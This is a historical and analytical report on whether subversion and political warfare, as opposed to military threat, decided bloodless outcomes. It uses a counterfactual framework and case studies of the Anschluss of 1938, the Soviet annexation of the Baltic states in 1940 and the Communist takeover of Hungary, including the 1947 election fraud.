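# Subversion and political warfare that decided outcomes without major fighting: the cases and what they show

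## Subversion, political warfare and how to judge their effect

Subversion and political warfare are ways for one state to change the politics of another without fighting it openly. The methods include propaganda, bribery, funding for opposition parties, agents inside ministries, economic pressure and threats. These methods are old. In the interview *A Measure Short of War*, the historian Jill Kastner told Paul Massari (2026) that Athens and Sparta backed factions in rival cities and secretly paid orators. In the last hundred years, subversion and political warfare accompanied several large political changes that involved little or no combat, including Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938, the communist seizure of power in Czechoslovakia in 1948, the fall of the Iranian prime minister Mohammad Mosaddegh in 1953 and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014.

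It is harder to judge how far the outside power caused these changes. If a government falls while a hostile neighbour is bribing its newspapers, the bribes may have brought it down. But the government may already have been failing, or its ministers may have feared the neighbour's army on the border. The question matters for the recent claim that advanced artificial intelligence could let a state win a conflict without fighting, because people who make that claim often cite cases like these.

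### The terms

In this report, subversion means hostile action inside another state that works through that state's own people and institutions to weaken, redirect or replace its government. For example, in the 1870s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck used bribes and a press campaign to nudge the French public towards keeping a republic, because he thought a restored monarchy would endanger Germany.

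Kastner and the political scientist William Wohlforth use the word more broadly. Their book *A Measure Short of War* (2025), as quoted in Strategic Studies Quarterly's review, defines subversion as any "hostile, unwanted action" within a rival's borders that aims to weaken its authority or alter its policies. Kastner's *It's dictators, not democracies, that are vulnerable to subversion* gives nearly the same definition. An assassin who crosses the border, shoots a minister and leaves without local help has committed subversion on their definition but not on the narrower one. The narrower definition is useful because it isolates the mechanism whose power is in dispute. Lennart Maschmeyer's *Subversion* describes that mechanism as exploiting an adversary's own systems and turning them against it.

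The standard definition of political warfare comes from George Kennan, then director of policy planning at the US State Department. His *Policy Planning Staff Memorandum* (1948) defined it as the use of "all the means at a nation's command, short of war" to achieve national objectives. These included open measures, such as alliances and the Marshall Plan of economic aid to Western Europe, and secret ones, such as support for friendly groups abroad and encouragement of underground resistance in hostile states. RAND researchers later used the definition as the starting point for a study of hostile measures short of conventional war, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal.

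Kastner and Wohlforth count an action as subversion only if it happens on the rival's territory and the target does not want it. Kennan's definition of political warfare has neither requirement. The Marshall Plan was therefore political warfare for Kennan, but it was not subversion of the Western European governments that welcomed the money. Most of what Kastner and Wohlforth count as subversion, from funding an opposition to sabotage, would also fit Kennan's definition.

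A definition as wide as Kennan's takes in most of foreign policy and makes the claim that "political warfare won" very hard to refute. Paul Smith's *On Political War* (1989) defines the term more narrowly, centring it on words, images and ideas, and treats economic pressure and subversion as separate tools that may be combined with political war. Smith also warned against treating secrecy as the defining feature, since propaganda is open by nature. The most useful definition for comparing cases lies between these two and covers the hostile use of all means short of open combat to change another state's politics. Strikes to disrupt the Marshall Plan in France, which communists were planning according to reports that reached Kennan in 1948, would be an example.

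Covert action is an operation abroad whose sponsor means to keep its own role hidden or deniable, such as the joint American and British operation against Mosaddegh in 1953. The US Code, in *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, defines it as activities to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". It excludes ordinary diplomacy and operations whose main purpose is to collect intelligence. Because the definition depends on intention, an operation still counts as covert action even if newspapers expose it the next day. Covert action and subversion overlap, but a state can subvert a neighbour openly, by broadcasting to its citizens or funding a party, and it can act covertly without local helpers.

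### Taking and compelling

The remaining terms depend on a distinction that the American strategist Thomas Schelling drew in the 1960s, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". He called the first brute force and the second coercion. Brute force has to overcome the enemy's strength. Coercion works on the enemy's wants and fears, so it needs a victim who has something to lose and can avoid losing it by giving way. The power to hurt succeeds best when a state holds it in reserve, whereas brute force succeeds when a state uses it.

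Brute force also works only where no cooperation is needed. Schelling's example is the policeman's "come-along" hold, which hurts the prisoner until he walks to jail himself. Similarly, an army can occupy a presidential palace, but it can't get a signed resignation or civil servants who keep working unless someone in the target state chooses to cooperate.

Schelling's chapter makes one point that matters most for bloodless outcomes: violence may have shaped an outcome even when it caused no destruction. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, yet violence made the Danes submit. Similarly, a kidnapping is still violent if the family pays and the victim comes home unhurt.

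Coercion takes two forms. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop someone from starting something. Compellence, a word Schelling proposed in *The Art of Commitment*, is a threat of harm meant to make someone act or give something up. Deterrence lets a state set up its defences and wait, whereas compellence requires it to start an action and stop only when the other side yields. The state therefore needs to set a deadline, because without one "tomorrow never comes". It also needs to give a believable assurance that yielding will end the matter, which is difficult for blackmailers and for large states making a "last" demand of small ones.

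Compellence need not involve a threat to shoot. In June 1945 French troops were holding the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against the wishes of their allies, and President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The pressure worked because the French depended entirely on those supplies, and they could not easily answer it with gunfire.

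In a fait accompli, the attacker takes something quickly, instead of demanding it or waging full-scale war, and leaves the other side to choose between accepting the loss and starting a fight. Crimea in 2014 is the usual modern example, though Brandon Colas writes in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* (2022) that the violence there was latent but present. The tactic relies on an idea Schelling borrowed from accident law, the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision. Once the attacker holds the territory, the defender has that last chance. According to the Dickey Center's notice *Dan Altman* (2026), the political scientist Dan Altman finds that the fait accompli has become the main form of conquest.

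Even professionals confuse compellence with brute force. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military practitioners, reports that a draft of US joint doctrine used "compellence" for what Schelling had called brute force. The two are hard to tell apart partly because one act can be both, depending on whose decision is being considered. Schelling notes that the bombs that fell on London in 1940 were meant to frighten Londoners, but for Churchill's government they were a practical nuisance that made people late for work. Something similar happens when governments fall. A threat that persuades police commanders to keep their men in barracks coerces the commanders, but it also deprives the prime minister of the police, even though he may not be afraid.

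### What "without major fighting" means

An outcome came without major fighting if no sustained combat between organised forces took place before it. Deaths, arrests and the use of troops do not rule a case out. A coup that kills hundreds of people in an afternoon can qualify, and so can a takeover in which the secret police remove opposition leaders at night. Denmark in 1940 also qualifies because organised resistance lasted only hours, although the country was taken by plain invasion.

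The words "before it" also matter, because a war that breaks out afterwards, even as a direct result, does not change how the earlier outcome came about. Philip II of Spain, by contrast, spent years encouraging Catholic risings and plots against Elizabeth I of England without success, then sent the Armada in 1588. Kastner treats this as the classic pattern of failed subversion leading to war.

### Three questions for every case

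The first question is what weaknesses the country already had. A split cabinet, an army that dislikes its government, a bankrupt treasury or a large minority that would rather belong to the neighbouring state are enabling conditions, meaning existing weaknesses that let outside pressure work. Earlier foreign meddling may have caused some of them, so it helps to fix a starting date and describe the country as it was then.

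The next step is to identify what the outside power added, as specifically as the evidence allows. This could be how much money it gave, to whom and when, or what threat it made and with what deadline. Saying only that it had "influence" is too vague. Outside pressure was decisive if the outcome would probably not have happened at about that time without it.

The third question is what force stood behind the pressure. It may be the outside power's own army, on the border or already inside the country, or the target's security services (police, secret police and army) if they have changed sides or will not act. Finding subversion in a case does not answer this question, because states rarely use only one instrument. Kastner says that the tools "stack", each continuing while the next comes into use, and rejects the common picture of a ladder from diplomacy through subversion to war.

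Some strategists would give the third question much less weight. Douglas Wilbur (2026), in *Warfare of Position*, borrows the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's idea of a long struggle over legitimacy inside schools, media and associations, and argues that this struggle often decides a conflict before fighting begins. Wilbur's opening example is the Malayan Communist Party, which had built a parallel administration with its own courts and taxes before its insurgency began in 1948. But the insurgents lost, so their preparation made the war harder for the British without deciding it. Wilbur's account of Taiwan has a related gap. Chinese influence there is supposed to make an invasion "either unnecessary or easier", but only the first would be a victory without fighting.

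### How to answer them

The basic tool is the counterfactual, an estimate of what would probably have happened without the outside act if everything else had stayed the same. Such estimates are always uncertain, but they are unavoidable because any claim that foreign pressure mattered implies that events would have gone differently without it. Kastner's comparison of subversion to a farmer's fertilizer also relies on a counterfactual: "you can't always tell how much it matters, but it can tip the balance".

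The order of events can rule out some causes. Money that reached an opposition party after the cabinet had resigned did not cause the resignation. Money that arrived earlier may not have caused it either, since outside powers often step up their pressure when they see that a government is likely to fall and want to be on good terms with its successor.

Because compellence acts on beliefs, the minutes and diaries of the decision-makers under threat come closest to showing why they gave way. These records can show whether they expected invasion, bankruptcy or desertion by their own police. The sponsor's papers are better evidence of intention than of effect. Kennan's memorandum, which still has several passages censored, describes planned projects in some detail but cannot show what they achieved.

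The last tool is to compare the case with a similar country, or the same country at another time, where the outcome differed. In an invented example, a small republic called Velia has a coalition government that has split over a trade treaty and an army chief who despises the prime minister. A larger neighbour funds a strike and threatens to cut off Velia's gas in ten days unless the prime minister resigns. The army chief refuses to break the strike, and on the ninth day the prime minister resigns. Two other episodes can be compared with this one.

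| Episode | Coalition split? | Army refuses to help? | Outside pressure? | Government falls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velia, this year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Velia, two years ago | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Torrin, a similar republic, this year | No | No | Yes | No |

Two years ago, Velia's government had the same weaknesses without this pressure, and the result was a bad month and a reshuffle. This suggests that the pressure was necessary for the resignation. It was not sufficient on its own, because the same strike fund and gas threat failed in Torrin, where the cabinet was united and the army loyal. In Velia the pressure was decisive, and the cabinet split and the army's refusal were enabling conditions.

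A decisive cause need not be the most important one. The coalition's split passes the same counterfactual test, because the prime minister might also have survived if the coalition had held together. The verdict is also fragile. If Velia's economy had collapsed between the two episodes, the earlier one would be a poor guide. If parliament had already had the votes to remove the prime minister that same week, the pressure would not have been necessary. And if the neighbour had had ten divisions on the border, we would also have to imagine them gone and ask whether anyone would have resigned over gas alone.

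UCSD's *Outline of Lecture 8* points out that successful compellence is easier to recognize than successful deterrence, because it produces a visible change and deterrence does not. People can still disagree about what caused the change, as the resignation in the Velian example shows.

### Two biases in the evidence

People remember successes better than failures. The fall of a government is recorded in history books, while a bribe that changed nothing may appear only in a closed archive. This inflates the apparent success rate and also makes causes harder to identify. Someone who studies only successes sees only the first row of the table, where pressure and weakness always appear together, and cannot separate their effects. The bias does not run entirely one way, since some failures become famous, such as the Reagan administration's long effort to overthrow the Nicaraguan government, and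 some successes have probably stayed secret. *Subversion* (Oxford University Press) also notes that most knowledge of the subject comes from the Cold War and from big powers manipulating small ones, which makes the record lopsided in another way.

The second bias is exaggeration, and both sponsors and targets have motives for it. Sponsors want credit and budgets. Kennan's memorandum called the Kremlin's political warfare the most refined and effective in history while proposing an American directorate to do the same thing. Kennan may well have believed it, but an official proposing a new organisation has reason to rate the opposing one highly. Among the targets, a ruler driven out by crowds would rather say that foreigners paid them than blame his own record, and a ruler still in office can use the same charge against domestic critics. Wohlforth warns democracies that overstating the threat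 can lead to "subverting yourself", by repressing suspected agents and undermining free speech.

Some people also have reasons to understate foreign involvement. Sponsors of covert action want to be able to deny it, and local winners want credit for the victory. Testimony is therefore most credible when it goes against the witness's own interest, as when an intelligence officer admits that an operation made no difference, or a deposed minister concedes that his own party had already abandoned him.

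## Austria in 1938 and the Baltic states in 1940

Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, and the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in August 1940. No sustained fighting preceded either annexation. In all four countries, a new government friendly to the larger neighbour gave the annexation a legal form, which makes the cases look like successes for subversion. The evidence for Austria is unusually good because a research office in Hermann Göring's air ministry kept transcripts of his telephone calls to Vienna on the decisive day. Allied prosecutors read them out at the Nuremberg trial of the Nazi leaders in 1945.

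### The failed putsch of 1934

Many Austrians had wanted to join Germany since 1918, but the peace treaties forbade the union, or *Anschluss*. After Hitler came to power in 1933, the Austrian government turned against the idea. The chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, ruled without parliament and banned the Austrian Nazi party in June 1933. Germany charged its citizens 1,000 marks to travel to Austria, which damaged the Austrian tourist trade but did not force Dollfuss from office.

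On 25 July 1934 Austrian Nazis tried to seize the government, with Hitler's knowledge and help from German party offices. Hermann (2011), in *Der „Anschluß“ Österreichs an das Deutsche Reich*, calls the attempt amateurish. Someone betrayed the plan, and the plotters had to postpone it because Chancellor Dollfuss had moved a cabinet meeting. They murdered Dollfuss, but the Austrian army put down the rising within hours. The Italian dictator Benito Mussolini, then Austria's protector, immediately moved troops to the border, and Hitler sent no soldiers to help the plotters.

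Austrian soldiers defeated the putsch, and Facing History and Ourselves' *Taking Austria* attributes its failure to the Austrian commanders, who did not join the Nazis as the Nazis had expected. Italy's troops played a smaller part by making it more dangerous for Germany to rescue the putsch when Germany had not yet rearmed much.

By 1938 Germany no longer faced much risk that Italy or Britain would defend Austria. Mussolini had drawn close to Germany after the Western powers opposed Italy's conquest of Ethiopia. In November 1937 the British minister Lord Halifax told Hitler that Britain mainly wanted any change in Austria to come through peaceful evolution.

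### Berchtesgaden and the weeks after it

On 12 February 1938 Dollfuss's successor, Kurt von Schuschnigg, visited Hitler at his mountain house near Berchtesgaden. Hitler had three generals on hand, one of whom had commanded the German air force in the Spanish Civil War, and warned that Austria could become a second Spain. That evening Schuschnigg signed an agreement to make Arthur Seyss-Inquart, a lawyer who worked with the Nazis, minister of the interior and security, which would put him in charge of the police. The agreement also required Austria to free imprisoned Nazis and let them engage in politics within the constitution. Hitler had wanted a sympathetic defence minister too, but the Austrians successfully resisted that demand.

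The agreement still needed the consent of the Austrian president, Wilhelm Miklas, and Hitler allowed three days for it. The German high command used that time to bluff, as described in the prosecution documents in Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT*. General Wilhelm Keitel proposed moving no troops and instead having agents and customs officers spread rumours that the army in Bavaria had cancelled leave and that railway wagons were gathering in Munich, Augsburg and Regensburg. General Alfred Jodl wrote in his diary on 14 February, "The effect is quick and strong." Miklas, who had first refused to appoint Seyss-Inquart, gave way.

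Notes by Franz von Papen, the German envoy, record Schuschnigg's admission that the threat had affected his concessions at Berchtesgaden. On 26 February Papen tried to persuade him that he had decided freely there, then asked whether he would have made the same concessions without pressure. Schuschnigg answered, "To be honest, no." Papen had no reason to invent a reply that contradicted his argument.

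Germany was also promoting Nazism inside Austria. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, had opened tourist offices in Vienna and Graz in 1937 that promoted Nazism along with holidays in Germany. By February 1938 he was preparing guest performances by German opera companies in Austrian provincial towns. After Berchtesgaden, where Germany had promised not to interfere, he wrote in his diary that he was approving "a lot of money" for propaganda in Austria. Large Nazi demonstrations followed in several cities. An Austrian minister later recalled that more than a thousand people had come from Bavaria for one in Salzburg.

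These methods had not brought the government down by the end of February. When the Nazi stormtroopers (SA) planned a mass march in Graz on 27 February, Schuschnigg banned it and sent an infantry battalion, with machine guns on the approach roads and aircraft overhead. The day apparently passed without incident. In a diary entry of 1 March quoted by Hermann, Goebbels complained that things were not working in Austria and that "in the end one really must use force".

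### From the plebiscite to the invasion

On 9 March Schuschnigg announced that Austrians would vote four days later on whether they wanted a free and independent Austria that was also German, Christian and united. The Nazis had long demanded a vote on union, but they opposed this one. Jodl expected it to produce a strong majority for Schuschnigg's side, and Hitler ordered preparations for an invasion. Under the directive of 11 March, troops would enter if other measures failed. They were to behave as if making a peaceful entry that the population welcomed, but to break any resistance "ruthlessly by force of arms".

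The demands grew through 11 March:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2:30 pm | Schuschnigg cancels the plebiscite, but refuses to call another and orders strong police measures |
| 3:05 pm | Göring tells Seyss-Inquart by telephone that Schuschnigg must resign, and that Seyss-Inquart must form the next government |
| About 4 pm | Schuschnigg resigns, but Miklas will not appoint Seyss-Inquart |
| 5:26 pm | Göring sets a deadline of 7:30 pm for the appointment and threatens invasion "along the whole line" |
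| 8 pm | Miklas still refuses; Göring tells Seyss-Inquart to act anyway |
| 8:45 pm | Hitler's headquarters issues the invasion order |
| About midnight | Miklas appoints Seyss-Inquart |

Schelling's point about assurances applies here because each concession was followed by a larger demand, and Schuschnigg had no way to ensure that yielding would end the demands. In a radio broadcast that evening, he said he was giving way to avoid shedding fraternal blood, and the government ordered the army not to resist. In the 8 pm call, according to the transcript on The Holocaust History Project, Göring told Seyss-Inquart that he was now "officially authorized". This authority came from a minister in Berlin because the Austrian president was still refusing to grant it.

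Germany also wanted a request for help. According to the trial record on PHDN, a history site, Göring's office learned only at 9:54 pm, more than an hour after the invasion order, that Seyss-Inquart had agreed to a telegram asking for troops. Another part of the transcript shows that Göring later told the German foreign minister, then in London, to deny that Germany had issued an ultimatum and to say that Seyss-Inquart and other Austrians had.

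German troops crossed the border on the morning of 12 March. They were poorly coordinated, but no one opposed them, and cheering crowds met them in many places. The new government declared Austria part of Germany the next day. On 10 April, with the German army in the country, the authorities held their own plebiscite and reported 99.73 per cent in favour of union, by 4,453,912 votes to 11,929.

### How much the Austrian Nazis did themselves

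The April figure is a poor measure of what Austrians had wanted in March. The historian Gerhard Botz, in Forum Politische Bildung's *1938* (1998), reports that Schuschnigg's officials expected 65 to 75 per cent to vote against union in the cancelled plebiscite. Botz thinks the estimate somewhat optimistic, and it already allowed for the regime's ability to manipulate the vote. Still, it implies that a firm core of about a quarter to a third favoured union. The illegal Nazi party had 164,000 members on the eve of the annexation, roughly 5 per cent of working Austrians. The share was 21 per cent among students and 7.7 per cent among public employees.

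These supporters took over much of the state before any German soldier arrived. At about 5 p.m. on 11 March, an official at the German embassy told Göring that the SA and SS, the party's two uniformed forces, had been on duty for half an hour. Friedrich Rainer, an Austrian Nazi leader, later reported that they occupied government buildings in Vienna after eight that evening. At 8:30 he ordered the party to take power in every province, and he claimed that it held all the important posts within three hours.

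Rainer was claiming credit for his party, so his account probably overstates how complete the takeover was. But he conceded that its success could be understood only in relation to Hitler's decision to settle the Austrian question under any circumstances. The timing supports that concession. A single battalion had been enough to stop the stormtroopers in Graz. Two weeks later they occupied the ministries, after Göring's ultimatums had forced Schuschnigg out and with a Nazi ally in charge of the police.

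Botz describes the annexation as three simultaneous processes: a takeover from above through Seyss-Inquart, a seizure of power from below by party members, and an intervention from outside. Weber, in *Vorarlberg im März 1938*, says that historians now agree on this reading, which corrects the convenient post-war story that Austria was only Germany's victim. The three processes need not have mattered equally. An armed rising in 1934 without German troops behind it failed in hours, whereas in 1938 the threat of invasion forced the chancellor out, kept the army in barracks and made it safe to join the winning side.

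The Austrian government had weakened itself too. Dollfuss and Schuschnigg had crushed the socialist labour movement, one of the least Nazi groups in the country, and had given its members little reason to defend the regime. Botz argues that this failure to mobilise potential defenders helps explain why the government collapsed so fast once Hitler and Göring threatened force. A government with broader support might have held out longer, or fought. Even with these weaknesses, Schuschnigg would probably have held his plebiscite on 13 March and won it had there been no German army to threaten him. By that test, the military threat was decisive. Subversion made the occupation much easier by giving Germany a chancellor it could use and a population partly ready to celebrate.

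### The Baltic base treaties of 1939

In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with a secret protocol that placed Estonia, Latvia and Finland in the Soviet sphere; a later agreement added most of Lithuania. Within weeks Moscow demanded military bases from the Baltic states. All three signed treaties of "mutual assistance" that admitted Soviet garrisons, on the terms that Communist Crimes, a website on the history of communist regimes, lists:

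| Country | Treaty signed | Soviet troops permitted | Ultimatum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 28 September 1939 | 25,000 | 16 June 1940 |
| Latvia | 5 October 1939 | 30,000 | 16 June 1940 |
| Lithuania | 10 October 1939 | 20,000 | 14 June 1940 |

The Soviet Union made military preparations while it negotiated. *Documents on the Soviet Military Occupation of Estonia in 1940* (Tannberg and Tarvel 2006) puts the force massed against Estonia and Latvia that autumn at 437,235 men, 3,635 guns and 3,052 tanks. The Baltic Fleet had orders to destroy the Estonian navy if the talks failed. According to an account published by the Lithuanian parliament, the Seimas, Stalin told the German foreign minister at the time that the Baltic states were "greatly intimidated" and that if Latvia refused a treaty, the Soviet army would deal with it quickly.

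The treaties promised to respect each country's independence and political system. In October Stalin told Georgi Dimitrov, the head of the Communist International, that the Soviet Union would not try to sovietise the three countries. "Time will come when they will do it themselves!" he predicted. On this view, local people would carry out the revolution under conditions created by the garrisons.

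### Finland's refusal

The Soviet Union made similar demands of Finland in the autumn of 1939, for territory near Leningrad and a naval base, and Finland refused. The Soviet Union invaded on 30 November and set up a "people's government" of exiled Finnish communists in a captured border town. Finns did not rally to it, and Moscow dropped it when it made peace with Finland in March 1940. Finland gave up about a tenth of its territory but kept its independence.

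This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison for the Baltic states. A puppet government backed by the Red Army achieved nothing where the defenders still held the capital. Finland also shows that refusing Soviet demands could preserve a state, though the war that followed killed some 25,000 Finns. It is much less certain that Estonia could have done the same. Finland had more people, far more room to retreat and a border mostly of forest and lakes, while Soviet planners expected to reach Tartu, Estonia's second city, on the first day of an attack.

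### The ultimatums of June 1940

By the summer of 1940 the Soviet Union had 66,946 troops and 1,065 tanks inside the Baltic states. Germany's rapid victories in Western Europe persuaded Moscow to complete its takeover, and its experience in Finland led it to prepare for resistance. Tannberg and Tarvel estimate that the force gathered against the three countries in June had about 435,000 men, 8,000 guns and mortars and more than 3,000 tanks. The Soviet interior ministry prepared camps for tens of thousands of Baltic prisoners of war. On 13 June, three days before Estonia received an ultimatum, the Soviet 8th Army drafted an order to cross the border, separate the Estonian army from the Latvian and "annihilate it".

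Moscow accused the three Baltic states of forming a military alliance against it. Thurston, the American diplomat in Moscow, reported that an informant had called the accusation completely unfounded, and that the move against Estonia and Latvia came "almost without warning" (*The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Thurston) to the Secretary of State*). The ultimatums demanded new governments and free entry for more Soviet troops. Latvia and Estonia had about nine hours to answer, and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said the army would crush any resistance. All three governments accepted. Lithuania's president, Antanas Smetona, proposed to fight, but his ministers refused, according to Military Wiki's *Occupation of the Baltic states*.

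Soviet troops entered Lithuania on 15 June 1940, and Latvia and Estonia on 17 June. Moscow then sent an emissary to each capital to choose a cabinet: Vladimir Dekanozov to Lithuania, Andrey Vyshinsky to Latvia and Andrei Zhdanov to Estonia. Ilmjärv (2005), in *International Reverberation to Incorporation of Baltic States by Soviet Union*, describes these "June governments" as created by Moscow and forced into power.

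The new governments held elections on 14 and 15 July with one approved list in each country. Lithuania had 79 candidates for 79 seats, and the official result gave the list 99.19 per cent of the vote on a turnout of 95.51 per cent. Estonia's opposition put up rival candidates in every district, and the authorities struck off all but one, on pretexts or by force. The new parliaments then asked to join the Soviet Union, which admitted all three countries between 3 and 6 August.

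### Why the Baltic governments yielded

The military balance explains most of the Baltic governments' decision to give in. Soviet troops already held bases inside each country, and a Soviet fleet was blockading the coast. Outside help was unlikely because France was collapsing, Britain was far away, and Germany had agreed to leave the region to Stalin. The governments had also made refusal harder by accepting the garrisons in 1939. That decision looked reasonable for eight months, while the Soviet Union largely left their internal politics alone, but it meant that any war in June 1940 would begin with Soviet troops already behind their lines.

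All three countries had authoritarian presidents. This may have contributed to their submission, because a few men could make the decision without facing a free parliament. Tannberg and Tarvel maintain that most of the population and many younger officers were ready to fight. If so, different leaders might have chosen war. The attack orders suggest that they would have lost, so the governments' choice probably affected how many people died that summer more than who ruled afterward.

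Some evidence supports the view that local subversion mattered. The Baltic states had their own communists, and others on the left were willing to serve in the new cabinets. In Tartu, the Estonian police soon began arresting people for the new authorities. Soviet accounts presented the changes of government as popular revolutions, and demonstrators did fill the streets of the capitals.

The order of events is strong evidence that military force mattered more than subversion in these cases. In Austria, local Nazis seized the ministries before the German army arrived, but only after Germany had threatened to invade. In the Baltic states, the "revolutions" of 17 to 21 June followed the arrival of Soviet troops. Latvian police were still able to break up a communist demonstration on the day Soviet forces entered Riga. Elsewhere Soviet tanks accompanied the marchers, and photographers had to keep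 the tanks out of the picture. When Estonian soldiers in Tallinn fought back against armed men in red armbands on the night of 21 June, Red Army armoured cars ended the battle.

Local communists therefore did almost nothing to bring about the surrender. They were useful afterwards, when Moscow needed ministers, candidates and a parliamentary vote to turn a military occupation into an apparently voluntary union.

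## Communist takeovers in Hungary, Poland, Romania and Bulgaria, 1944–1948

The change from occupation to one-party rule took between two and four years in Hungary, Poland, Romania and Bulgaria, whereas in the Baltic states the Soviet Union replaced three governments within days of sending in its army. Soviet troops entered all four countries in 1944 and 1945 while fighting Germany and its allies, so the takeovers started from a military conquest that killed a great many people. Communist parties then removed their rivals under Soviet occupation, without sustained combat except in Poland.

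### The common method

The Communists had little popular support and needed to avoid an early quarrel with the United States and Britain, which expected free elections, so they joined coalition governments with peasant parties and social democrats. These coalitions carried out popular reforms such as dividing up large estates. According to Kramer's *Stalin, Soviet Policy, and the Consolidation of a Communist Bloc in Eastern Europe* (2009), only Communists received the top posts in the interior ministries of Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia. From these posts they could purge the police, censor newspapers and arrest opponents.

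Because the Communists controlled the police, they could invent conspiracies. Officers arrested minor figures in a rival party, forced them to confess to a plot and used the confessions against the party's leaders. The rival party could defend the accused and risk a break with the Communists and the Soviet authorities, or expel them and stay in government. Each expulsion split the party further and left it more dependent on members who were willing to cooperate with the Communists. The Communists then absorbed the social democrats through forced mergers and held elections whose results they could manage.

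### Hungary's Smallholders lose their majority

Hungary's Communists lost the free election of 4 November 1945. The Independent Smallholders' Party, a moderate party with strong support among farmers, won 57 per cent of the vote and 245 of the 409 elected seats, while the Communists won 17 per cent. The parties had already agreed, under Soviet pressure, to govern together whatever the result, and after the election the Communists demanded and obtained the interior ministry.

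The Hungarian Communists' leader, Mátyás Rákosi, described the party's approach in a 1952 lecture to party officials, translated into English as *How we took over Hungary* (Rákosi, 1952). He said that the Communists were willing to share most offices but held the state security police "from the first day of its establishment". They also kept the army to 12,000 men until 1948, although the armistice and the peace treaty allowed 65,000 to 70,000. Most of the 12,000 were patrolling the borders and Budapest had no garrison, so the Smallholders had no armed body to turn to if the police acted against them.

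In March 1946 the Communists, Social Democrats and National Peasant Party formed a Left Bloc and brought more than 40,000 demonstrators onto the streets of Budapest. They demanded that the Smallholders expel 21 deputies they called reactionaries, and the party did so. The expelled deputies, led by Dezső Sulyok, had wanted firmer resistance to the Communists. They had also opposed a new law against threats to the republic, which the police later used against other Smallholders. The party still had 224 seats, enough for a majority.

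The Smallholder leaders expected Soviet troops to leave once a peace treaty restored Hungary's sovereignty, and they made concessions in order to survive until then. *Strike a Blow!*, an article in the Hungarian history magazine *Rubicon*, calls this policy misguided. The policy was a reasonable gamble if the troops were going to leave, but waiting for the treaty also gave the Communists a reason to finish taking power before it took effect in September 1947. Soviet troops stayed on after that to guard the supply line to their forces in Austria.

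The decisive conspiracy case began with seven or eight friends who met to discuss a democratic Hungary after the occupation. The political police tapped telephones, planted provocateurs and tortured prisoners into confessing that Béla Kovács, the Smallholders' general secretary, had ordered the creation of an armed espionage organisation. Parliament refused to lift Kovács's immunity as a deputy. The prime minister, Ferenc Nagy, also a Smallholder, then agreed with Rákosi that Kovács would report for questioning and remain free.

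Kovács went to the political police headquarters on 25 February 1947. Zoltán Pfeiffer, a Smallholder politician and lawyer, went there too and got him out. At about eight that evening, Soviet soldiers took Kovács from his flat. When the speaker reported the arrest to parliament the next day, the deputies accepted the news in silence. Kovács did not return to Hungary until 1955.

Police pressure, demonstrations and forged evidence had failed to remove Kovács while parliament supported him, but Soviet soldiers arrested him in a single evening. Rákosi later wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet comrades had been right to take matters "into their own hands". Kenez (2022), in *Before the Uprising*, dates the end of the Smallholders as an independent force to this arrest. Further expulsions ended the party's majority.

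The Communists forced Nagy out at the end of May. Baják and Ihász (2008) write in *The Hungarian National Museum History Exhibition Guide 4* that he had formally demanded Kovács's return and had opposed nationalising the banks. While he was on holiday in Switzerland, the Communists accused him of leading the conspiracy, and Rákosi threatened him until he resigned. He did not return to Hungary. According to Kenez, the available documents suggest that Rákosi proposed removing him, though he needed Soviet approval to do it. The new prime minister, Lajos Dinnyés, was nominally a Smallholder but had no following in the party.

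### The election of August 1947

The Communists called an early election for 31 August 1947 and began by reducing the number of hostile voters. *The Minister in Hungary (Chapin) to the Secretary of State* (1947), an American diplomatic telegram, reported that registration committees were striking people off the electoral roll on absurd grounds, disqualifying Jews as former members of Nazi organisations and old women as prostitutes. Minutes of a county party meeting that July record advice to organisers not to respect the laws too much, but to avoid abuses that were too glaring.

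Chapin reported estimates of exclusions ranging from 300,000 to more than a million. The political police counted 466,853 in mid-August, 8.4 per cent of the people considered, but that figure includes people whom the law did bar and others who later appealed successfully. The Communists had hoped to exclude 700,000 to 800,000.

The best-known fraud used blue registry slips, which let people vote away from home. Communist activists travelled around by car and lorry, voting repeatedly with forged slips. The Hungarian Parliament's *Forged provisional registry slips used in the elections of 1947* puts the number printed at half a million and the number used at 200,000. The interior ministry admitted at the time to no more than 20,000 abuses, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Communists Lead* (1947).

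The figure of 200,000 is close to the target of 208,693 the Communist leadership set before the vote. Afterwards the head of the political police reported only 62,981 false votes. Polling records from one county, Jász-Nagykun-Szolnok, support the lower figure. The target there was 9,840 false votes, but officials recorded only about 3,240 votes cast with slips of any kind, and more than a thousand of those came from election workers entitled to use them.

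The effect of the slips can be estimated from the official total of 4,994,338 valid votes. The table subtracts the false votes from both the Communist vote and the total, on the assumption that all of them went to the Communists. The governing coalition consisted of the Communists, the Social Democrats, the National Peasant Party and what remained of the Smallholders.

| False votes removed | Share of all valid votes | Communist share without them | Coalition share without them |
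|---|---|---|---|
| None (official result) | – | 22.2% | 60.7% |
| 20,000 (interior ministry) | 0.4% | 21.9% | 60.6% |
| 62,981 (political police) | 1.3% | 21.3% | 60.2% |
| 200,000 (Hungarian Parliament) | 4.0% | 19.0% | 59.1% |

Even if the slips produced 200,000 false votes, the highest estimate, the Communists would have come first without them, with 911,001 votes to the next party's 824,259. At 14,000 votes per constituency seat, 200,000 false votes were worth about 14 seats, and 63,000 were worth about four.

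The slips may have had a larger effect through a bonus in the electoral law, which gave the coalition most of the 60 seats on the national list if it won more than 60 per cent of the vote. It took 56 of them, about 20 more than its share of the vote would have earned. If more than about 90,000 false votes were cast, the coalition would have missed the 60 per cent mark without them. The slips could have gained it between four and 34 of the 411 seats. Since it won 271, it would have kept its majority either way.

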